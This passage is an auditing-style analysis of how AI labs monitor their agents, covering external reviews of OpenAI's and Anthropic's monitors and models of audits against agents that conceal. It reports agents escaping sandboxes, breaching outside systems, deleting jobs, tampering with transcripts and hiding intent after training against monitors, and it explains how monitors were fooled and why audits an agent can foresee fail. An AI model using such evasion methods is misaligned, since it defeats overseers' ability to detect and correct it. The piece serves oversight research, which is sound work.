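METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, each sent one researcher to examine the monitoring from July 21 to August 11, 2026. According to their public summary, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the two researchers had access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert it.

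In accounting terms, this was largely a test of the control's design, like a walkthrough. The researchers focused on coverage and subversion, so they provide much less evidence of how often the monitor misjudges violations it reads. They could have failed to notice a high miss rate on ordinary overeager actions.

The outside reviewers found faults that could have left agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every fault affecting its production safeguards, but they have not checked the repairs. An accountant who found a broken control would retest it after the repair before relying on it. Faults outside the production safeguards may also remain open, and Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fixed most of the faults, not all. The review covered only the system as it stood on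 or before July 21, so the faults it found may be gone, and newer layers may have faults of their own.

*External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed.

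There is a good case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how to evade a working monitor would help anyone who wanted to evade it, including a future agent that read it. But the right to remove findings would also let a company hide whatever made it look worst, and readers of the summary cannot tell why a finding was removed. The reviewers could protect readers without revealing any evasion method if they were free to state how serious the removed findings were and whether removing them had changed the overall picture. METR and Redwood expect later evaluations to be more open. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, notes that the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring fully transparent to the public.

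The METR and Redwood researchers used OpenAI's computers, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site. These conditions address AI companies' worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. They also prevented the researchers from taking the data away and having a colleague repeat the analysis, so re-performance would need a second visit.

Payment is another common threat to independence. METR (2026) took no money from OpenAI for its separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident and described this as its standard policy, which presumably applied to the monitoring review too. That investigation covered what the agents did, mostly between July 7 and July 13, but not OpenAI's own inquiry or planned repairs, so it can't replace a second test of the monitors.

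### Was 99.9% of the traffic monitored?

OpenAI had earlier said that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The reviewers' estimates are lower, but they measure different things. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports two figures for Codex. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) specifies that a third, wider estimate is for traffic through the Responses API, which software uses to call OpenAI's models.

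| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 99.9% (OpenAI) | Internal coding traffic that OpenAI monitored |
| 99.2% (METR) | Internal Codex traffic eligible for monitoring |
| About 10% (METR) | Eligible Codex traffic left unreviewed, May to July 2026 |
| 75% to 94% (METR) | Internal agent traffic through the Responses API eligible for monitoring, for models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 |

Traffic is *eligible* if the monitor was supposed to review it. If 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible and the monitor skipped a tenth of that, it reviewed about 89% of all Codex traffic (0.992 × 0.9), leaving nearly 11% unreviewed. That is about a hundred times the 0.1% that OpenAI's figure implies.

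OpenAI's statement may still be true. If "monitored" meant that OpenAI had connected the traffic to the monitor, the statement is about eligibility and should be compared with METR's 99.2%. The remaining difference of 0.7 percentage points could come from different dates or ways of counting traffic. OpenAI also made its statement earlier, and the 10% figure applies only to May through July. OpenAI's staff had noticed the gap behind the 10% figure before the outside reviewers arrived, and closed it during their visit. This counts in favour of the company's own checks, although the gap had lasted for months.

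The 89% figure is the one that matters to an external auditor. If the monitor misses 10% of the violations it reads (an invented rate), it would catch about 90 in 100 violations at 99.9% coverage and about 80 at 89% coverage. This assumes that violations were as common in the unreviewed traffic as in the reviewed traffic. If they were three times as common there, about a quarter of all violations would have gone unreviewed, and the monitor would have caught only about 66 in 100.

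The Responses API estimate is the most worrying of METR's figures. It covers work outside Codex by OpenAI's stronger models. The range is wide, with substantial uncertainty in both directions, which suggests that even people with access to the code found it hard to establish how much of this traffic the system was meant to monitor. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, another Reuters report, gives the same range for internal agent traffic from these models in general. A reader who saw only the 99.9% figure could easily have thought it described all of OpenAI's agents.

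OpenAI now claims wider coverage. In October, it reported that it monitored all internal Codex traffic, and every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitored most workloads. In November, it claimed to monitor its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. These statements again describe what the system is meant to cover. An auditor could test them by taking a random sample of sessions from the company's computing or billing records and checking whether the monitor recorded a verdict for each.

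### The Hugging Face replay

OpenAI tested its new monitors on the incident that prompted them by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company says it believes responders would have had time to step in before the agents reached any external services.

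The result is believable, and the test was worth running because a monitor that failed on this incident would be of little use. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and no independent validation has appeared. The company also improved the monitors after studying the incident, so the incident resembles the attacks that Apollo Research shared with Anthropic rather than those it held back. In any case, one success in one trial would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5%.

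This incident was also easy to detect. It lasted for days and involved many agents coordinating through a shared message board, and the monitors needed to flag only one of them. If the monitors had a 1% chance of catching each of 300 agents, and those chances were independent, they would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of raising at least one alert. A single agent that quietly leaked one file would give them far fewer opportunities. The recorded agents also could not react to the new monitors. A live agent that knew about them might have written less in its reasoning or tried to evade them.

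The false-alarm rate matters as much as the 30 hours. A monitor that raised hundreds of alerts a day would also have flagged the incident in time, but the security team might not have reached that alert. An outside reviewer could test for this by replaying the incident among a few hundred harmless evaluations, without telling the responders which was which, and measuring how long they took to act on the real incident.

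A shortage of warnings was only part of the problem in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, says that a cybersecurity tool had alerted the company on June 27, and that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An extra alert 30 hours before the breach would have helped only if someone had responded to it better than to the earlier ones.

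OpenAI acknowledges that its response is still limited. Diario TI reports that, outside the training of its most advanced models, alerts reach human responders only during working hours, and that alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off. If the working-hours limit applied to a cybersecurity evaluation like the one in July, an alert at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning, which is about twice the warning time in the replay. Monitoring "all internal Codex traffic" is still useful because the company can study the flags later, but an auditor should treat it as a way to find violations afterwards rather than stop them.

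Before the replay, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August, had already argued in hindsight that safeguards the company used in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the main problem in July was that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in the evaluations where the incident began, rather than that the monitors were too weak. In that case, extending monitoring to every evaluation of the strongest models is probably a bigger improvement than the added layers, and an outsider can verify it more easily.

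An incident in September is better evidence than the replay because it happened live. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models and resumed on October 1, after 11 days. Every step worked, from detection to a decision that delayed the company's own training. However, this is a single case that OpenAI chose to report, and it could not have reported an incident that its monitors missed.

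### Agreements with outside evaluators

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of OpenAI employees. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four evaluators, including METR, whose part of the work concerns monitoring. After the pilot, the obvious first step for METR is to check the repairs and repeat the coverage estimates on the expanded system. It would be even more informative to measure the miss rate by planting violations in live internal traffic and following each one through all the layers to see whether a person responds.

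Within OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review the company's judgements about whether its protections are sufficient, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Accountants look for a line to the board, among other things, in an internal audit function, though "may" does not specify how often either body looks. OpenAI also runs teams of its strongest models that continually try to break out of its isolated training systems. These exercises test the containment, and they would also test the monitors if OpenAI published how many of the attempts the monitors had flagged.

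How useful the new agreements are to outsiders will depend a good deal on who controls publication. Employee-like access lets an evaluator find more, but if OpenAI can still remove findings and the evaluator is not free to disclose the removal, the public may learn little more than it did from the pilot. The agreements would be most useful to other auditors if they let METR publish its coverage and miss rates, with the dates and versions they apply to, and kept only the methods of evasion confidential.

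## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it

The METR and Redwood researchers who visited OpenAI examined the monitoring system itself. Anthropic also uses another form of review, in which an outside body judges the company's written argument that the risk from its models is low. Anthropic's internal monitoring is part of the evidence for that argument. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries call this kind of argument a *safety case*.

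Anthropic first tried this in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers models up to July 15, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

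### Eight claims

The chapter on misalignment rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, which are roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Three more are about what the models are inclined to do. Anthropic argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that its models very probably have no severe, hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It also expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

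The fifth and sixth claims are about safeguards, including monitoring. Anthropic considers it likely that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in a known way or only in certain situations. It considers this only "somewhat likely" if a model were thoroughly misaligned without anyone knowing, which is the case where the safeguards would matter most. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

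The report also contains a review of the assessment by Claude, which an auditor should treat as a self-report.

### What the monitors read

Anthropic's main monitoring system for internal use reviews transcripts of what agents did after the fact. Models read the transcripts, a second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read what remains. About 50 cases a week reach the researchers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account on ai.rud.is. The monitors are Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, which are weaker than the strongest models they monitor. A weaker monitor can still recognise a deleted database but may not follow a subtle change to a training program.

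The monitors read all the output of some commonly used agent software, 0.2% of some other traffic and 0.02% of the rest. Anthropic says most high-risk internal use happens where it has monitoring, but Diario TI notes that the company gives no percentages. Without them, an outsider cannot work out what share of violations the monitors would read.

Some agents ran entirely outside the monitoring system. In one case ai.rud.is describes, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agent from skipping the checks, though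 monitoring still does not cover every employee.

### The arithmetic of a 0.2% sample

If the system draws each transcript independently at a sampling rate *r*, the chance that it draws at least one of the *n* transcripts in an incident is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Sampling rate | Incident in 1 transcript | Incident spread over 100 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
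| 0.2% | 1 in 500 | 18% |
| 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |

At a 0.2% sampling rate, an incident would have to span 347 transcripts to have a 50% chance of entering the sample, and about 1,500 to have a 95% chance. If the monitor catches 80% of the violations it reads, the 18% chance falls to about 15%. It could be lower still if the system selects whole sessions, because 100 transcripts from one session would then count as a single draw.

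A 0.2% sample of ten million transcripts contains 20,000. Even if none of those contains a violation, the full ten million could contain up to 1,500, at 95% confidence. That limit may be reassuring about minor rule-breaking, but it is nearly useless for catastrophes, because even one would be too many.

### How the July incidents came to light

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Diario TI and ai.rud.is report that the incidents occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

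Accountants inspect more where the risk is higher, but Anthropic only lightly sampled the cyber evaluations, where the risk was high. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cyber evaluations as unusually likely to produce this kind of behaviour. The company acknowledges that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

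Anthropic found the three incidents by searching old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed its own. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude might have had internet access. The search missed another set in which Claude had access because it started from a list that left out some of the evaluations, much as an accountant would miss unrecorded debts by checking only the recorded ones. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts that METR had requested, and the missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

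Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is useful, but a search that finds four out of four known incidents could still miss up to 53% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. The people who designed the search also knew what the four looked like, which may have made them easier to find.

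A search for one kind of violation can miss others. Diario TI, citing The Hacker News, reports that a Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on July 18 and that Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28.

Another of the company's controls failed without leaving any record. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were off for traffic from contractors who rate Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this failure as more serious than the change in the misalignment rating. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped logging their flags, so the absence of flags was no evidence that the traffic was safe. A record of whether the classifiers were running, like the readiness record in cars, would have revealed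 the failure. Anthropic later had a model review the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

The 0.2% rate describes the system up to mid-July. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. For evaluations, it has also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

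The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to ai.rud.is, the main reason was a UK AI Security Institute test in late July, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and acted against real targets. Anthropic admitted that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". The company was right to be cautious, but this gap between the rating and the arguments is a weakness in the safety case, because if serious new evidence changes the rating but not the argument, the rating was probably not really based on the argument.

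### What METR concluded

METR published its review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They therefore assessed the report's argument and did not retest the monitors or inspect transcripts.

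Diario TI reports that the reviewers concluded the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the safeguards. The reviewers pointed to areas with reduced coverage, simple ways to disable the monitoring, and human review that came days late. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi similarly writes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

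Earlier in the year, a METR researcher had spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the monitoring by acting in place of a misbehaving model. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Anthropic has fixed some of the faults he found, one of them within a day. METR added that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. A model does much of its planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR judged that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

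That finding supports the October conclusion. The monitors were weak against a skilled person who could plan in private, and current models did not have that combination of skill and privacy.

### Agreeing without relying

An auditor can accept that the risk is low while giving the internal checker no credit for it. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it has to be inclined to do so, be able to do so, and get past the safeguards:

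risk = P(inclined) × P(able, if inclined) × P(safeguards fail, if inclined and able)

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model is inclined to cause a catastrophe and a 1% chance that such a model would be able to. Even if the safeguards always fail, the risk is 0.02 × 0.01 × 1, or 0.02%. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones well. An auditor who would tolerate a 0.02% risk can agree with the developer without testing the monitors. In accounting terms, the auditor has found inherent risk low enough to set control risk at 100%.

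In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's size, questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

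This kind of agreement doesn't show that the monitoring works. An insurer who read only that METR considers the risk low might assume that METR had found the monitoring adequate. The insurer might then rely on the monitoring to prevent harms such as the deletion of a customer's files, which a model can cause even if it isn't capable of carrying out a catastrophe unnoticed.

### When the models improve

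A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities applies only to models with those limits. If the chance that a misaligned model would be able to cause a catastrophe rises from 1% to 50%, the risk without safeguards rises to 1%. Bringing it back to 0.02% would require safeguards that fail at most 2% of the time. The auditor would then have to rely on a checker that was previously unnecessary, and would need evidence that it fails that rarely. A more capable model would probably also be better at evading the checker.

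The developer may not know when that point has arrived, because a model could deliberately underperform on capability tests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts this possibility. Anthropic also concedes that models may understand its monitoring better than researchers believe, which would weaken the company's confidence that models cannot exploit the gaps.

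Capabilities are also growing faster. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the rate, a safety margin that would have lasted a year lasts six months. The section METR reviewed covers automated research, not misalignment, but the same growth reduces the safety margin for both.

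Anthropic has rated its misalignment risk as low since August, and it kept that rating for its November model, Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees. Because the rating now applies to a stronger model, an auditor would have to reassess how much it depends on the safeguards.

### Lagging monitors and anchored reviewers

Oversight can also deteriorate when nobody is trying to defeat it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, applies safety methods from older industries to a generic AI company based on public information from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The researchers use one method, STPA, to examine how each control could be unsafe. They use another, FRAM, to examine whether ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause a failure even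 when controls work as designed.

One problem they identify is that monitors lag behind new models. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* explains that a new model behaves differently from the day it arrives, but the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until someone updates them. The gap is widest when staff get a model before anyone has finished testing it or built monitors suited to it. A monitor's miss rate that an auditor measured on the previous model may therefore be wrong for the new one during the period when people know least about it.

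An agent's explanation of its work can also sway reviewers. Coding agents submit their work with an account of what they did and why, and people who read the account first tend to accept it. Diario TI reports an example from METR's work on Anthropic in which the reviewer was a model. In an incident involving Mythos 5, this monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

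This seems to conflict with METR's earlier finding that monitors would have caught its researcher immediately by reading his notes. The likely explanation is that he knew he was attacking the system, and his notes would have shown it. Anthropic's preliminary view of the July incidents is that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. A monitor reading such reasoning would find a justification for the action rather than an admission of wrongdoing. The classifier in Claude Code avoids this problem by never reading the agent's prose, but it would also miss an openly stated plan.

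A developer could run the monitor both ways and investigate if either version raises a flag. The developer would first have to measure the false alarms, because a monitor that flags half the actions in a real incident may also flag many harmless actions when it isn't given the reasons for them.

Other problems build up slowly. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, someone removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Agents also write tests meant to catch their own mistakes, and those tests can have the same blind spots as the agents. Anthropic has described a related failure in its own training, in which monitors flagged some flawed training environments but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

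The hazard analysis relies on public descriptions of how companies are supposed to work, so it can suggest where to look for problems but can't establish how often they occur. FRAM also assumes that people are doing their best under pressure, an assumption that fails if an agent is gaming the controls. The researchers propose that companies publish summary figures and give the full operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

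### Accenture and the embedded evaluators

The proposal for a designated auditor doesn't specify who the auditor should be. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first *embedded evaluator*, an outside body whose staff work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This access lets evaluators observe training and question staff instead of judging only a written case. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work.

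Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* says its purpose is to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. A harsh finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. US rules already bar auditors of listed companies from most direct business relationships with their clients.

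Anthropic has not answered the objection directly. It did not respond to NPR, and Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which do not mention the conflict. Anthropic came closest to a reply when it acknowledged that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are still unsettled. It pays Accenture directly, and says it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Those pilots would address the problem of Anthropic paying for its own evaluation, but not Accenture's interest in selling Claude.

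METR also has ties to AI companies, which it discloses. It takes no payment from them but uses their products for free. It acknowledges that this, along with its access to unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with other company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. In so small a field, a joint sales business is easier to avoid than shared history.

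Control over publication matters as much as money. For the October review, Anthropic could veto the whole text or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers can then tell whether the public evidence is incomplete, which the terms of the OpenAI pilot did not guarantee.

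In October, Anthropic also gave a six-person METR team employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His firm sells security services, but his point about the team's size is fair. Six people could not read much of what Anthropic's agents produce, so they would have to spend some of their time checking which of the company's own monitors they can trust.

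## Random audits of an agent that can hide evidence

A six-person evaluation team can inspect only a tiny share of what a company's agents do. Tax authorities have the same problem and rely on deterrence. They audit few returns, but nobody knows whose will be next, and anyone caught underpaying owes the missing tax plus a fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual condition for deterrence, which is that an organisation complies if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the fine plus any other loss. A small chance of detection is therefore enough if the fine is large.

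An agent that breaks the rules may be able to reduce its chance of being detected. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden (2026) model this in a working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* According to Market Business News, a provider in their model sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can follow an authorised path or take an unauthorised one, and it can spend effort making the unauthorised action harder to detect. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements, so it is not evidence of how real agents behave.

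### Why more audits lead to more concealment

The algebra here is a simplified reconstruction of the argument, not Gans and Holden's own notation or functions. It uses six quantities:

- *g* is what the agent gains from the unauthorised action.
- *q* is the chance that the provider audits the action.
- *F* is the penalty in the agent's objective if an audit finds the violation.
- *h* is how much the agent conceals, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything it can).
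- *k* sets the cost of concealment, which is kh²/2, so each further step costs more than the last.
- *s* is the chance that an audit still finds a fully concealed violation.

An audit finds the violation with probability 1 − (1 − s)h, so the violation costs the agent, on average,

C = kh²/2 + qF[1 − (1 − s)h]

Concealing slightly more adds kh to the first term per unit of *h* and takes qF(1 − s) off the second. The agent does best where the two are equal:

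h = qF(1 − s)/k, up to a maximum of 1

Doubling the audit rate therefore doubles concealment until the agent is hiding everything it can. More audits also raise *C*, even after the agent adjusts, as long as an audit has some chance of finding the violation. The agent violates only if *g* is greater than *C*, so violations with small gains stop, and the ones that remain have larger gains and are better hidden.

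Suppose 1,000 agents each have one chance to commit a violation, and their gains from it are spread evenly from 0 to 4. Let F = 10, k = 4 and s = 0.2.

| Audit rate | Agents that violate | Chance that an audit finds a violation | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 770 | 84% | 65 |
| 20% | 580 | 68% | 79 |
| 40% | 320 | 36% | 46 |
| 50% | 250 | 20% | 25 |

When the audit rate doubles from 20% to 40%, violations fall by 45%, but the number found per audit falls by 71%. An auditor who used findings per audit to measure misconduct would overestimate the improvement.

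Findings can also fall while violations rise. If a new model halves the effort needed to hide evidence and the audit rate stays at 20%, violations rise from 580 to 660, but the number that audits find falls from 79 to 48. To distinguish this from a real improvement, the auditor needs a separate estimate of how often an audit finds a well-hidden violation.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) presents a related model of companies and regulators. It also finds that deterrence becomes harder when AI makes it cheaper for a company to redesign what it does. It adds that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, especially when there are too few people to review the flagged cases. For an AI agent too, *q* should count only completed audits.

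### Rare audits and surviving evidence

Gans and Holden find that infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions. Some evidence must survive concealment, the agent must not learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to make the penalty large enough.

In the illustration, auditing 1% of actions is enough if the penalty is just over 1,000. Every violator would conceal fully, which lowers its payoff by 2, and would still face an average penalty of 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 2. The total loss equals the largest possible gain, so no violation is worthwhile.

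If no evidence survives, *s* is zero, and an agent can remove all risk by spending 2 on concealment. The half of the 1,000 agents that gain more than 2 from violating will then do so, even if the provider audits every action and sets a penalty of a million. To deter them, the provider would have to reduce that gain or raise the amount an agent must spend on concealment.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that hides an ability. If the agent can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a less capable one, an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot tell the two apart.

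A full record helps, but it doesn't bring *s* up to 1, because some violations are hard to recognise even with one. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) examined 33 violations that had passed a panel of three reviewers who saw only the final submissions. When the same panel received every reasoning step, command and output, it caught 21 of them. The other 12 looked like legitimate mathematics or modelling even in the agents' reasoning. These were difficult cases, since the panel had already missed all 33 once.

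The agent may also be able to alter the record. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts and about 7% of the transcripts contained fake tool calls. A tamper-evident record would reveal later changes.

### When the agent can see the audit coming

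An agent that knows which actions the provider will audit can commit violations in all the others without having to conceal anything. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) simulated this in *Blindfold* with an audit rate of 20%. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of 500 episodes, but the violation rate estimated from the audits was 0.0%.

They also prove how far such audits can underestimate the violation rate. The largest possible error is

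(1 − q) × D

where *D* measures how well the agent can distinguish audited from unaudited work before it acts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With q = 0.2 and D = 1, the error can reach 80 percentage points. Auditing more often reduces the error but does not make the estimate valid, because the extra audits also make the auditor more confident in a figure that is still too low.

An imperfect warning weakens deterrence too. Suppose the agents in the illustration receive a signal of whether an audit is coming, and it is right 90% of the time in either case. At an audit rate of 20%, an agent that receives an all-clear has only a 2.7% chance of being audited. Violations rise from 580 to about 730.

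The evidence that real models exploit such signals is limited. Zhu and colleagues planted an instruction telling GPT-4.1 mini to hold back if it saw an audit notice, and the model followed it often enough to make the audits misleading. In a live run, the audits gave an upper limit of 19.0%, but the true rate was 20.5%. Removing the notice solved the problem. The experiments don't show that a model would look for signs of an audit without being told to.

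If an audit doesn't need to stop an action, the simplest protection is to choose which actions to audit after the agent has acted. For audits that must come earlier, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-lived personal agents, randomises which claims to check, on the grounds that a predictable audit is no better than no audit if the agent games it. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* applies the same idea to testing. A misaligned AI system that cannot tell tests from real tasks may either reveal itself during a test or behave well on real tasks in case they are tests.

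The agent acts on what it believes, so an audit that might not exist could also deter it. Gans made this argument in an August 2026 newsletter about false data planted as a tripwire for attackers. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which quotes him, cautions that not knowing whether a tripwire exists does not generally have the same effect as a known risk of the same average size. The reconstruction above treats the two as equal.

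### What a penalty is for a model

Rare audits fail if the provider cannot raise the penalty. With the penalty *F* fixed at 10 and an audit rate of 1%, 975 of the 1,000 agents in the illustration would violate. To deter them all at that penalty, the provider would have to audit every action.

It is unclear what would count as a large penalty for a language model. The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so fines and imprisonment may not deter them. Designing agents to value these things could be dangerous, because an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down.

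A provider can take away an agent's access to its tools, but that penalty is limited by how much the agent's objective values access. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) gives an example in which each review of a violating agent has a two-in-five chance of triggering a restriction, and the provider decides after *n* reviews. The restriction deters a violation if

g ≤ δⁿ[1 − (3/5)ⁿ]L

where *L* is what the agent loses and *δ* is how much it values the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a single review deters gains up to 36% of *L* and three reviews deter gains up to 57%, but ten deter only up to 35%. More reviews make detection more likely, but they also delay the penalty.

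The closest match to Gans and Holden's penalty is a deduction from the model's score during training, but some training methods weaken the effect of large deductions. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several answers to the same task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A common version divides each answer's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows that the effect of heavy penalties is then no longer proportional to their size.

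Suppose all 16 answers in a group cheat, and an audit catches one. After subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation, the caught answer scores −3.87 and each of the others +0.26, whether the penalty was 10 or 10,000. Training therefore slightly reinforces the uncaught cheats, and if they escaped because they were better hidden, it also reinforces hiding. In one of the paper's experiments, random audits of about a third of the answers, with a penalty of 2.5, failed to suppress cheating.

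Training can therefore produce the concealment the theory predicts even if the model never calculates anything. An experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), which Ghosh (2026) describes in *Truthgate*, is consistent with this. A monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating on two kinds of exploit, compared with 60% for one that saw only actions and outputs. But when the researchers trained the model too hard against the monitor, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

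### Whether models respond to the threat of an audit

After training, a provider can still warn an agent that someone will check its work. Ghosh tested several such warnings on Claude Sonnet 5.5, using 60 programming tasks. No correct program could pass the tests for these tasks, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated.

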